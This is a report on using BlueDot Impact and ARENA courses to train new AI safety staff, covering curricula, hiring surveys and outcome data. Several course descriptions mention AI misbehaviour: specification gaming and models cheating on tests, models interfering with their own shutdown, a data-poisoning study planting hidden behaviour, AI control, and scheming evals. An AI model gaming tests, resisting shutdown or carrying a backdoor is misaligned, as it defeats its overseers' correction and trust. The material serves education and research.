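# Using BlueDot Impact and ARENA courses to onboard new staff in AI safety

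## What are the BlueDot and ARENA courses, and what must a new hire learn?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or systems that act against the people who run them. One part of it is AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended. People work on AI safety at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and at small nonprofits. Many of them first trained in other fields, such as software, physics or public policy, and need training in AI safety when they start.

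An employer can do that teaching itself or use outside courses. The two best known come from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs free online discussion courses, and ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a coding bootcamp in London. Each offers a taught programme, with a cohort and teachers, as well as materials that people can work through alone. An employer can assign the materials right away but can only encourage a new hire to apply for the programme.

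### What a new hire has to learn

Onboarding is the training and orientation between accepting a job and doing it without close help. It must include conceptual preparation, which means learning the arguments about AI risk, the research agendas and the disagreements. People in the field use shorthand, and a newcomer who doesn't know it will struggle to follow a meeting.

New hires must learn the difference between outer and inner alignment. Developers train a model by scoring what it does and adjusting it towards higher scores. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a score that captures what the developers want. If they score a coding model on whether its programs pass a set of tests, the model may learn to rig the tests, which researchers call specification gaming. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the model to adopt the goal that the score is meant to teach. Even if the score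 captures exactly what the developers want, the model might learn a different goal that earned the same scores during training, and then follow it once conditions change. A fix for one problem can leave the other unsolved, so colleagues who confuse the two will misunderstand each other. New hires must also learn about instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep itself running and gather resources.

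MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) gives a sense of how much of this a beginner encounters. MAIA is a student group at MIT, and its eight-week summer reading group covers AI trends and forecasts, outer and inner alignment, threat models (accounts of how a disaster might happen), technical approaches and policy.

None of that helps someone get an experiment to run. Engineering preparation means being able to write, run and debug the code that safety research needs. Most of this is machine learning code, which builds or studies systems that learn from data. *ARENA 2.0* (O'Rourke and McDougall, 2023), a report on the bootcamp's second run, called hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck for starting a career in AI safety". Participants said that undergraduate courses left out the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Degrees may cover it a little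 better now. A new hire who will write policy briefs needs far less of this preparation than one who will train models.

Employers can screen applicants for both kinds of preparation. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, asks all applicants for a deep interest in AI safety, and asks technical applicants for experience in machine learning and software engineering.

It can't ask for knowledge of Redwood. Every employer has its own research bets and reasons for them, codebase, way of sharing out computing time, and rules about who checks a result before anyone outside sees it. A new hire learns these from colleagues and internal documents.

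### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot's courses grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum of readings that the AI researcher Richard Ngo designed in 2021. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, led the online version of the course, which was run by a Cambridge group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

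The course had eight weeks of readings. Organisers put participants into groups of four to six by how much they already knew, and each group met with a facilitator for 90 minutes a week. The first half of the course covered the reasons for worrying about AGI and the second half covered proposed technical solutions, with a project at the end. By late 2021 a round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators, and the organisers offered facilitators $1,000 each for the next round.

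Ngo wrote in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* that the curriculum gave a high-level understanding of the alignment problem and did not aim to teach practical programming or machine learning. Almost from the beginning, people could either take it as a taught programme with a discussion group or read the materials on their own.

In 2022 the team behind the course, which had also run a sister course on alternative proteins, set up BlueDot Impact to work only on courses. (It is unrelated to BlueDot, the Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases.) The new organisation's first AI safety course had 400 participants, and it added courses in AI governance and biosecurity in 2023. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports that more than 10,000 people have taken its courses. The organisation has raised $71 million and has 20 staff, with plans to grow to 50 over the next year. It moved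 its headquarters from London to San Francisco in 2026. It now also runs in-person programmes and has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people who are changing careers or starting projects.

BlueDot's AI courses were known for some years as AI Safety Fundamentals. BlueDot has since given each course its own title, but the old name is still used, for example by MAIA's reading group. An employer who sees it on a CV should ask which course the applicant took.

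The courses are free for participants. BlueDot Impact describes the usual format as two to three hours of reading, followed by a two-hour live discussion with about eight peers and a facilitator who knows the subject. Most courses can be taken over five days at about five hours a day or over five weeks at about five hours a week. The five-week version fits around a full-time job.

| Course | Length | Intended audience |
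|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 hours | People of any background; BlueDot recommends starting here |
| Frontier AI Governance | 25 hours | Technical professionals considering governance, people early in policy careers, and policy professionals adding AI expertise |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 hours | Machine learning researchers, software engineers, and policy professionals who need technical depth; assumes a basic grasp of how language models learn |
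| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 30 hours | Software engineers and early researchers who can already code |
| Biosecurity | 30 hours | Engineers, scientists, policy professionals and entrepreneurs; no biology needed |
| The Future of AI | 2 hours, self-paced | Complete beginners |

Participants spend the Project Sprint on their own technical project instead of following the usual course format. Someone in the field mentors them each week.

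### ARENA and its forerunner

ARENA grew out of a different tradition, the programming bootcamp. Callum McDougall founded it and, with Kathryn O'Rourke, wrote the report on its second run. That run lasted six weeks in May and June 2023, in London offices shared with MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. O'Rourke and McDougall built the curriculum from researcher Jacob Hilton's deep learning syllabus, feedback on ARENA's first run, and an earlier bootcamp, MLAB.

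Redwood Research first ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) with Lightcone Infrastructure over three weeks in Berkeley in January 2022. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. Participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs, plus lectures and readings. They built small things in a planned order rather than starting by reading papers or trying to reproduce whole ones. In Redwood Research's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp*, Shlegeris explained this choice by saying that people learn faster when they find out quickly whether their code works.

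ARENA adopted that method and some of the content. When a prospective applicant who had already done a related bootcamp asked where to join in 2023, ARENA answered that the first week of the older curriculum matched its own first week quite closely. ARENA mostly added length and depth, with more time for projects.

Redwood Research ran its own bootcamp, MLAB, but did not present it as training for its employees. Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* invited students, young professionals, and people with a track record in alignment or effective altruism who wanted to brush up their machine learning. The last group could have included people with jobs at safety organisations. Shlegeris said he had picked up some useful details while preparing the material, which is the closest thing to staff training in the public record.

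Redwood did find staff through MLAB. After the first run, it hired three of the 28 participants and three of the teaching assistants, and a fourth participant turned down an offer. About two thirds of the participants were students who couldn't take a job straight away, so Redwood made offers to about four in ten of those it could have hired immediately. This differs from onboarding because these people did the training before Redwood hired them.

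Four months later, Redwood was already planning changes to the curriculum. It wrote in its call for the second run that its research on the inner workings of transformers had left it with "a bunch more opinions". Even an employer's own course can fall behind what its researchers think. The second MLAB took place in August 2022, and Redwood has no plans for another.

In *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) announced ARENA's third run, a four-week programme in January 2024 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for safety organisations and training programmes. ARENA is still there, and BlueDot has desks in the same building.

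ARENA's money comes largely from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In 2023 it recommended $223,569 for Conjecture, the AI company that was to host the programme, and a second grant through another organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a further grant of about $318,000, and the 2025 page of the same name records one of about $1 million. O'Rourke and McDougall had described the 2023 run as "quite expensive", and they planned to lower the cost per desk partly by moving to LISA.

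The ARENA bootcamp now takes four or five weeks, full-time and in person. ARENA scheduled its ninth run for 5 October to 6 November 2026, with about 30 places. The first week, a review of neural network basics, is optional. The next three cover the internals of language models, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evals, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Participants spend the last week on a project. On most days they program in pairs through structured exercises, with help from teaching assistants. ARENA pays for travel, housing and meals but doesn't pay a stipend, and it lists no tuition fee. An employer who sent someone would therefore pay little beyond that person's salary, but would have to do without them during the course.

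ARENA keeps a new hire away from work for much longer, though. O'Rourke and McDougall estimated that the six-week version took at least 240 hours, or 40 hours a week. At that rate the current programme takes 160 to 200 hours, at least five times as long as a BlueDot course.

### People entering the field

Both organisations designed their courses mainly for people who want to get into AI safety, so onboarding new staff is a secondary use. BlueDot's founders wrote in 2022 that they wanted to help people with relevant skills take "the career-switching leap", and BlueDot still describes its purpose as finding people who could help and supporting them to work full-time on AI safety. One of ARENA's four stated goals is to speed up participants' move into the field.

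ARENA wants applicants who code well in Python, know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and already have an idea of how they might contribute to AI safety. In its report on the eighth run, held in May and June 2026, ARENA wrote that it is "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". That run drew 571 applications, and 26 people finished. Twelve of the 26 held doctorates or were working towards them, and eight had worked or done research in AI safety before. With so many applicants for so few places, no employer can count on a place for a particular new hire. The timing is also awkward, because applications for the October run closed on 12 July, twelve weeks before the start.

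Some ARENA participants already have jobs lined up. Six of the 26 in the eighth run had full-time posts in AI safety that were due to start within four months, and all six had received their offers before the bootcamp began. At the end of the fifth run, eight people held confirmed offers, most of them made before the bootcamp. ARENA reported that those who came with an offer wanted to take part largely because the content would help them do the job better. They were between accepting a job and starting it, a gap that onboarding is supposed to fill. But ARENA describes their own wish to prepare, which is weaker evidence than an employer's decision to send them.

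BlueDot's audience is more mixed. Its governance course is partly for policy professionals who want to add AI to their expertise, and BlueDot says it has trained government policymakers and technical staff at leading AI companies. Some of them presumably took a course while in those jobs, but BlueDot's figures don't show whether they did so on their own initiative or at an employer's request.

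## How do employers use these courses in practice?

Employers could use the BlueDot and ARENA courses in four ways. They could expect applicants to have taken one already. A new hire could take one between accepting the offer and starting work. After that, the employer could assign a course in the first weeks or run its own group using the readings or exercises.

The best evidence is for the courses' use in hiring, where leaders of safety organisations have said they value BlueDot's courses. Some people take ARENA with a job already lined up, though apparently by their own choice. There is much less evidence that employers assign either course to new staff or teach them from its materials. Some organisations run reading groups for new staff, but no employer appears to have said publicly that it does either.

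### Expecting the course before hiring

AI safety leaders recommend BlueDot's courses to applicants more often than any other training, according to *Survey results*, a newsletter from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In 2025 the nonprofit asked 38 people who run AI safety organisations whom they planned to hire and how applicants could prepare. Other programmes that several leaders named were the Talos Fellowship in AI policy, the MATS research programme, and fellowships from the Centre for the Governance of AI, ERA in Cambridge, and Pivotal.

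Several leaders said that a fellowship or a BlueDot course of about 25 hours can give someone enough knowledge of AI to get hired, provided the person is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience. They excluded jobs in technical AI research, but this still covers many jobs, such as operations, communications and much policy work.

The leaders said that a course can be enough, which falls short of requiring one and leaves room for people who learned the same things elsewhere. They were also giving advice to job hunters, so we can't tell from their answers what they do with people they have already hired. 80,000 Hours didn't publish how many leaders named each programme, so BlueDot's lead could be large or small. Some of that lead may come from BlueDot's size, since more than 10,000 people have taken one of its courses and a leader is likely to have met a few of them.

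ARENA isn't on the list, but employers may still value it, because the newsletter included only programmes that came up more than once and ARENA trains about 30 people at a time. However, the survey isn't evidence that employers expect ARENA.

80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career guide for managers and operations staff, gives three reasons why an employer would want new staff to know about AI safety before they start. First, senior staff sometimes have to stand in for the leadership, so they need to know why it makes the decisions it does. For example, a team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will spend its money differently from an ordinary charity. Second, people tend to work better, and enjoy the work more, when they believe in the mission. Third, the knowledge takes time to teach, and staff with urgent work hesitate to spend that time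 on training.

The last reason is the most relevant to onboarding. An employer that hires only people who already know the arguments leaves part of its training for applicants to do in their own time before the job begins. Some experienced people learn this only when they apply for a job that fits their background and get a vague early rejection, often because they didn't show enough understanding of AI safety or the organisation's priorities. People in the field call this a lack of "context".

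How much context an applicant needs depends on the job and the employer. 80,000 Hours says that applicants usually need less for well-defined work, such as building an organisation's IT or HR systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a detailed view of AI risk that affects all its work, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, works on many questions and has less of a shared view.

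A course is also only one way to prepare for a job in AI safety. The guide suggests BlueDot alongside a list of 11 essential readings, a career grant and several programmes for people in mid-career, and it advises experienced people to apply for jobs before they feel like experts. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that they find it easier to advance candidates who have written about AI safety online. A good blog post lets an employer judge what a candidate understood, while a course listed on a CV only shows attendance.

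Neither BlueDot Impact's course nor ARENA's appears in an Anthropic advert for a technical job in the UK, Apollo Research's advert *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, METR's *Careers* page or Redwood Research's careers page. Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR measures what AI systems can do on their own.

The one exception is BlueDot Impact itself. Its 2024 advert for an *AI Safety Specialist* to redesign its AI safety course counted having taken or facilitated an AI Safety Fundamentals course as a sign of fit, but didn't require it.

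| Employer | Staff concerned | What the employer looks for | BlueDot or ARENA course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Technical staff | Experience with language models, reinforcement learning or research papers is a plus; no need for formal certifications | Not mentioned |
| Apollo Research | Evals researchers and engineers | Experience running experiments, clear scientific writing, strong software engineering | Not mentioned |
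| METR | Applicants in general | Some mix of coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and a work trial of about two days | Not mentioned |
| Redwood Research | Technical, generalist and operations staff | Interest in AI safety, good communication; technical experience for technical jobs | Not mentioned; sends people who want a fellowship to MATS or the Astra Fellowship |
| BlueDot Impact | Specialist to redesign its AI safety course | Knowledge of AI safety | A sign of fit, but not required |

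BlueDot Impact asked for less AI safety knowledge when hiring someone to run its courses day to day. In *AI Safety Course Operations Specialist*, an advert for a temporary job from January to May 2025, it described knowledge of AI safety as helpful but expertise as unnecessary.

Apollo clearly knows about ARENA, since the two share a building in London and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, gave a careers talk during ARENA's eighth run. But Apollo advised applicants to prepare by doing hands-on evals projects, for example from its own starter guide. It suggested building tests for AI agents in Inspect, a software library from the UK AI Security Institute, and listed experience with Inspect as a bonus.

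ARENA teaches Inspect in its evals week, so a graduate would arrive at Apollo with some relevant practice. But Apollo would assess that skill through its take-home test and three technical interviews, where someone who had learned Inspect on their own could do just as well.

### Taking the course between the offer and the first day

Employers and new hires often have weeks or months to fill before the job starts. ARENA has the best figures on people who use it for training. Six of the 26 people who finished its eighth run, in May and June 2026, had full-time AI safety jobs lined up before the bootcamp began.

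At the end of the sixth run, in September and October 2025, four of the 27 participants had offers of full-time work in technical AI safety starting within four months. ARENA didn't report when they received the offers, so some may have come during the bootcamp. It described the offers as being "to pursue (or to continue pursuing)" such work, which suggests that at least one of the four may already have been in the field. At most 15% of this group had secured a job before arriving, compared with 23% of the later group. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance.

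ARENA doesn't report that any employer sent these people to the bootcamp, suggested it to them or paid them while they attended. The employers must at least have accepted a start date after the bootcamp ended. They may have wanted their new hires to get the training, but the hires may equally have been waiting for a visa or have asked for a later start for some other reason.

ARENA selected 31 people for its sixth run, and one of them took an outside job offer instead of attending. ARENA didn't say what the job was, but the case suggests that an employer who wants someone quickly may not wait five weeks for them to finish the bootcamp.

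ARENA is also hard for employers to plan around because its applications close early. For the eighth run, ARENA closed applications almost 16 weeks before teaching ended. Apollo Research aimed to have new evals staff start two to three months after their first interview. Someone who first heard about ARENA at that interview couldn't have applied, finished the bootcamp and started work on time. People who manage both probably applied for the bootcamp and for jobs at about the same time.

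Some ARENA participants may have been employed while they took the course. When the eighth run began, eight of the 26 participants described their occupation as AI safety work or a fellowship, and ARENA noted that it was attracting more people who already worked on AI safety and wanted better machine learning skills. An employer could send existing staff to build these skills. But ARENA's category also includes independent researchers and people who had just finished another programme, so it's unclear how many of the eight had an employer.

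BlueDot's courses would fit into the gap much more easily. A new hire could finish one in five days, or over five weeks while working out a notice period. An employer could recommend one, at no cost, in the email that confirms the offer. Some employers may well do this, but BlueDot hasn't published figures like ARENA's on how many participants have already accepted a job in the field.

### Assigning the course in the first weeks

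The closest thing to evidence on this question is a single sentence in 80,000 Hours' career guide for managers and operations staff. It reports that some organisations have begun to teach new staff about the field during onboarding, despite the pressure on their time. They use reading and discussion groups, trips to conferences and more mentoring from colleagues. The guide doesn't name the organisations or what their staff read.

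Like BlueDot's courses, these groups pair a weekly reading with a discussion. They might use BlueDot's readings too, but the shared format is weak evidence of that because reading groups have long worked this way. An employer could just as easily choose the papers that its own researchers argue about.

One employer, Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, has published its own reading list to help new employees learn the background in machine learning, especially on language models. The list sorts papers into tiers, and Elicit suggests reading the first tier on every topic before starting the second. Its author tried to balance papers that help with running machine learning in a product with papers on techniques that will matter as models grow. Elicit has kept updating the list and marks papers added after 26 November 2025 with a symbol. The introduction doesn't say that employees have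 to finish the list.

Elicit builds a commercial product, so its needs differ from those of a small safety nonprofit, but its example is useful because it is so specific. The company decided that newcomers had a gap in their knowledge and chose papers to fill it. The list covers some of the same subjects as ARENA, but new staff read papers, while ARENA participants write code.

In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of AGI go well and would put more staff time into learning and thinking about advanced AI. An outside course is an obvious option after a change like this, particularly for staff who had mostly worked on other problems. But 80,000 Hours didn't say how its staff would learn or mention any course, so this example shows only that an employer can need its staff to learn more about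 AI.

No frontier lab (a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that builds the most advanced models) appears to have published a document that assigns either course to new staff. The UK AI Security Institute and the funders don't appear to have done so either. This is weak evidence that they don't use the courses, because most employers keep their onboarding documents private, and a team leader can send a new colleague a link to ARENA's exercises without writing a policy about it.

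BlueDot Impact's publicity can give a different impression. It writes on its website that its alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. The page for its introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, lists 25 places where alumni work, including OpenAI, METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the European Commission, NATO and *Time* magazine.

BlueDot's list of where its alumni work is evidence about careers, not onboarding. A student might take the course and join Anthropic two years later, or an Anthropic engineer might take it in the evenings out of curiosity. In both cases, BlueDot could truthfully say that an alumnus works at Anthropic, even though Anthropic had nothing to do with the training. It would be onboarding only if Anthropic had asked a new employee to take the course. The list doesn't include when people took the course, when they started their jobs,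 or whose idea it was to take the course, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases.

The list doesn't prove that the course helped anyone get a job, either. So many people have taken BlueDot's courses that it would have alumni at many large employers even if the courses had made no difference to their careers.

Most testimonials describe people entering the field. In BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Operations Bootcamp*, an economist says the governance course helped them move to a job in the UK government's AI Directorate. Another graduate says the alignment course played a crucial part in their successful application to MATS. A third already had a background in responsible AI in the public sector and had designed training programmes, which is closer to an existing employee learning more. None of them mentions an employer asking them to take the course.

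BlueDot could learn much about how employers use its courses by asking on its application form whether the applicant's employer asked them to take the course. If it also asked when the applicant started the job, it would know how many people were using the course for onboarding.

An employer that wanted to onboard new staff with BlueDot's courses would mainly have to give them time, since the courses are free. New hires wouldn't need to draw on a professional development budget, such as the one METR gives its staff or the $1,000 a year Apollo Research offered. The operations bootcamp, which consists of online group discussions for operations specialists, takes six hours, short enough for someone's first week.

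### Borrowing the materials for an in-house group

Groups other than employers commonly borrow from these courses. BlueDot Impact has estimated that more than 100 local groups around the world use its curriculum. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a Finnish bootcamp for 12 people that borrowed from ARENA.

ARENA encourages outside programmes to teach its materials, and calls them "ARENA satellites". It wrote that it had mostly just made the materials available until the sixth run of its bootcamp, after which it decided the bootcamp was working well enough to put more effort into helping satellites. It planned a better online platform and new content for people who wouldn't be ideal participants for the London bootcamp. It also offered to help anyone who wanted to run a version in the San Francisco Bay Area. That offer is presumably open to employers, though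 ARENA didn't mention them.

The closest example to workplace training is *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government*, a five-week series for policymakers and government staff. Its organisers adapted BlueDot's AGI Strategy curriculum for government, with attention to city budgets and public safety. They expected participants to apply the material in their jobs. But participants signed up individually through a public events page, and no government department appears to have run the series for its own recruits.

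A safety employer could adapt the materials similarly, keeping BlueDot's readings on the main arguments about AI risk, replacing some of the others with its own research plans, and having a colleague lead the discussion. A technical team could pick the ARENA exercises closest to its work. An evals team, for instance, might want the exercises on Inspect but have little use for those on the internals of language models. No named employer is known to have adapted either course in these ways.

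Employers can also use each other's training materials. For example, Redwood Research still lets people request its MLAB curriculum, which ARENA drew on to build its own.

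## What can a new hire do after each course?

A new hire who has finished BlueDot's Technical AI Safety course should be able to follow a conversation between safety researchers and understand what they disagree about. One who has finished ARENA should be able to write and run small versions of safety researchers' experiments. These expectations rest mostly on what the courses contain and what participants say about themselves. Neither organisation appears to have published a test of what people can do at the end, or ratings from employers who hired them.

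### BlueDot's Technical AI Safety course

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course has six units, taken over six weeks or six days. Each unit follows BlueDot's usual format of reading and some writing, then a two-hour group call. Applicants don't need to know how to code, and BlueDot offers a two-hour beginners' course to those who don't yet know roughly how language models learn.

Unit 1 of BlueDot Impact's course covers why safe AI might be hard to build. In one reading, the researcher Ajeya Cotra asks readers to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a large company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help, some will do whatever pleases the child, and some want the company for themselves. All of them can interview well, so the child may struggle to tell who wants to help. Developers could face the same difficulty if they train a model that understands its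 work better than they do. Participants also read about real examples of specification gaming, in which recent models cheated on their tasks.

In Unit 2, participants study ways to make a model safer during training. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, developers use these comparisons to train a second model to score answers by how much people would prefer them, and the first model is then trained to earn high scores. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* describes how this went wrong when OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model. A coding mistake reversed the scores, and the model learned to write the most obscene text it could.

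Other lessons in the unit cover training data and how to supervise work that people can't easily check. BlueDot Impact assigns research on removing dangerous material from training data, and a study in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. On supervision, it offers optional papers on debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides which is right.

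Two of the four core readings in BlueDot Impact's Unit 3, which is about evals, work well as a pair. One is about AI systems that choose harm over failing at their task. In the other, researchers at Google DeepMind re-examined an experiment in which models had interfered with their own shutdown, and found that the models stopped doing this once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. A new hire who remembers the second reading should know to check the instructions before concluding that a model wants to survive.

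Participants then spend an hour on how one company tests its models, choosing from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. For Anthropic, BlueDot Impact assigns the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more dangerous, and two system cards, which are long reports on a developer's tests of a new model. These are some of the most directly useful readings in the course for someone joining an evals or policy team, because colleagues will refer to them often.

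BlueDot Impact's Unit 4 covers interpretability. Its introductory readings include an essay that calls the search for mechanistic explanations misguided. Participants then move on to techniques such as the probing classifier. To build one, a researcher records a model's internal activity as it reads, for example, true and false sentences, and trains a simple program to tell the two apart from that activity alone. If the program also works on new sentences, the model's activity contains information about truth. The model may not use that information, though, so a good reader of probing papers looks for evidence that it does.

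In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*, participants assume that some dangerous systems will exist anyway and ask how to limit the damage. They learn about AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and about filters that block dangerous requests and answers. They also read about the threats of AI-enabled coups, pandemics, the collapse of critical infrastructure and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as they hand more decisions to machines. They then do an exercise called "Break the kill chain". A kill chain is the series of steps an attacker must complete.

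BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* is about what to do next. Its readings include advice for software engineers on making a first contribution in under a week, and participants finish by writing a one-page plan. A new hire needs this unit least because they already have a job, so an employer could replace it with a page on how their own project fits into the field.

Participants do a fair amount of writing. The course outline, also called *Technical AI Safety*, allots an hour and 40 minutes to the main lesson on evals. The core readings take 40 minutes of that, which leaves about an hour for exercises. The practical interpretability lesson takes two hours, and only half of that is reading.

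Danilo Canivel's *technical ai safety*, a public collection of one participant's coursework, is a good example of the work the course produces. For Unit 3, Canivel designed an evaluation and analysed Anthropic's policy. For Unit 5, Canivel chose gradual disempowerment, divided it into seven phases, marked the points where someone could interrupt it and proposed defences. Canivel also wrote code for Unit 4, including a probing classifier on a small open model, but it's unclear whether BlueDot set that work or Canivel added it. The course doesn't require coding, so employers can't assume that other participants did the same.

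BlueDot Impact has described its discussion calls in fairly general terms, as a place to clear up uncertainties and debate opinions, and as a way of making sure people do the reading. In 2022, the discussion plans were a few open-ended prompts. By 2024, according to BlueDot Impact's *alignment participant user interviews*, groups were doing set activities based on readings and exercises they had completed beforehand. BlueDot Impact also tests would-be facilitators with a mock discussion before taking them on.

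The calls let a new hire explain an argument aloud and hear someone object to it, which they can't do by reading alone. One participant in an earlier BlueDot course reported being able to "hold my own" in conversations with experts about AI governance. Another participant, a software engineer who had already done some reading, wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the course had filled many gaps and left them with "a working map" of parts of the field they hadn't seriously engaged with before. A map is about what anyone could expect from 30 hours, and it helps a new hire work out in their first month which of their colleagues' projects are related and why.

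### AGI Strategy and the Project Sprint

BlueDot Impact has two other courses that an employer could confuse with this one. AGI Strategy is the broader introduction, with readings about governments and companies as well as models. One lesson in *Unit 4*, on "defence in depth", is about preventing dangerous AI training, and participants read an open letter calling for an international AI treaty. Optional readings cover the governance of computing power and whether AI needs an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. BlueDot expects participants to finish with an opinion on which threats matter and early ideas about how to deal with them.

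A new operations manager or policy analyst would probably get more from AGI Strategy. A research engineer would get more from Technical AI Safety, though BlueDot strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy first. Together the two courses take 55 hours, well over a week of full-time work.

The Project Sprint is the only one of the three built around a technical product. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* gives its length as 25 hours, although BlueDot's course list gives 30. Participants choose a small project, such as extending a paper or improving research code, discuss it in a weekly one-hour call with about eight peers and an expert, and then publish a write-up. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR, repeated existing evals in Inspect and fixed problems in TransformerLens, a library for looking inside language models. The mentors help participants choose and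 narrow their projects but don't teach them to code.

Canivel's Sprint project shows how far a strong participant can get. Canivel trained an open model on the business documents of an invented, safety-focused AI company, and its refusal rate on borderline requests rose from 60% to 87%. Canivel also trained a model on similarly styled documents from an invented logistics company, and that one refused 83%, so most of the change apparently came from the style of the documents rather than the AI company's values. Research teams want new colleagues to run this kind of comparison without prompting. However, Canivel also lists 17 experiments in reinforcement learning and was not a beginner, and most people will produce less in 25 hours.

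### What happened to BlueDot's 2022 participants

BlueDot Impact's most detailed figures on results are in *2022 AI alignment course impact*, a follow-up of the 342 people offered a place on its 2022 alignment course, an ancestor of Technical AI Safety. Staff used application forms and CVs to estimate that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. They then searched for all 342 online and surveyed them in January 2024, by which time 123 were working on AI safety more or less full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

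The rise can't all be credited to the course, because people who apply for a course on AI alignment are much more likely than most to end up working on it anyway. Of the 105 extra people in the field, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. About two years had also passed, which is plenty of time for a motivated person to find a job. To isolate the course's effect, BlueDot would have needed a comparison group of similar people who didn't take it, and it didn't report on one. It could have started with the roughly 108 applicants it turned down, although they may have been weaker candidates.

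The other 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes that most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course. Its conclusion counts all 20. By either count, the course brought at most 6% of the people offered places into the field. The true effect could be larger, because the course may have helped some of the 85 to find work sooner or to find better jobs. It could also be smaller, because people who hadn't planned an AI safety career may become interested in one for other reasons.

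Another problem with the 123 is that some of the people BlueDot now counts as graduates may have gone to only a few calls. BlueDot admits that in 2022 it didn't know who was doing the readings or who attended each session. It has since begun to track attendance, and it breaks up groups with low attendance so that everyone has active peers.

The study, like BlueDot's list of where its alumni work, is about careers. Even a perfect version wouldn't show whether the course makes a new hire better at the job, because someone could be among the 123 and still do the work badly.

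### ARENA, week by week

BlueDot Impact doesn't appear to offer a course on ARENA's material, as its course list contains none. It names ARENA among the competitive programmes that its technical course prepares people to apply for, and includes ARENA's interpretability exercises as optional material in Unit 4. An employer that wants new staff to practise coding therefore has to look beyond BlueDot's readings.

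A typical day at ARENA begins with a lecture, followed by paired exercises. Participants fill in a short form each evening, which ARENA uses to pair them with people they work well with. In the eighth run, about ten of the 26 participants criticised the lectures, most often for being rushed, and about as many praised them.

In the optional first week, participants practise using PyTorch, the programming library that most AI researchers use, and write code for backpropagation, the method for calculating how to change each of a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. In the eighth run, 25 of the original 27 participants took this week, including many with years of academic experience. Researchers hired from other sciences, such as neuroscience or particle physics, may not be fluent in PyTorch even if they have a doctorate.

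In the second week, participants write a transformer and then study what happens inside one. For example, they look for the circuit, or set of model parts, that completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They also use sparse autoencoders, tools meant to separate the many concepts mixed together in a model's activity. This week was the most popular of the eighth run. Some people reported getting through only about half the material, so an employer can't assume that every graduate has done every exercise.

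In the third week, on reinforcement learning, participants build two kinds of agent that learn by trial and error in simple simulated environments. A DQN agent estimates how much reward each possible action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. A PPO agent adjusts its behaviour directly, in small steps. After each attempt, the code divides the new version's probability of taking an action by the old version's, and stops encouraging the change once that ratio leaves a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2. Without this limit, one lucky attempt could change the agent's behaviour for the worse. Participants then write code for RLHF, which BlueDot's participants read about, and use PPO to apply it to a language model.

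In the fourth week they build evals by choosing a danger to test for, using a language model to help write the questions, and running the test in Inspect. They also build agents by giving a model tools and a loop in which to use them. Participants in the eighth run found these exercises less polished than the earlier ones and got less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong eval from a weak one, including baselines and statistical significance. These are serious gaps for anyone joining an evals team, because an eval can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing.

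The project in the last week is the closest ARENA comes to unsupervised research. A week is short, especially since it also includes careers talks and conversations with former participants, and several people wanted more time. The eighth run also included a hackathon, which gave participants a second chance to run a small study from start to finish.

### One exercise in full: building a transformer

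ARENA's chapter on transformers guides learners through writing GPT-2. *Transformers from scratch*, an outside study guide to the chapter by arena-in-12-weeks, divides the work into stages: writing the architecture, checking it with GPT-2's published weights (the numbers that OpenAI's training produced), then training a separate, smaller model and using it to generate text. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of the same design, so someone who can write a one-layer transformer has done most of the thinking needed to write it. ARENA asks about this one-layer version in its surveys.

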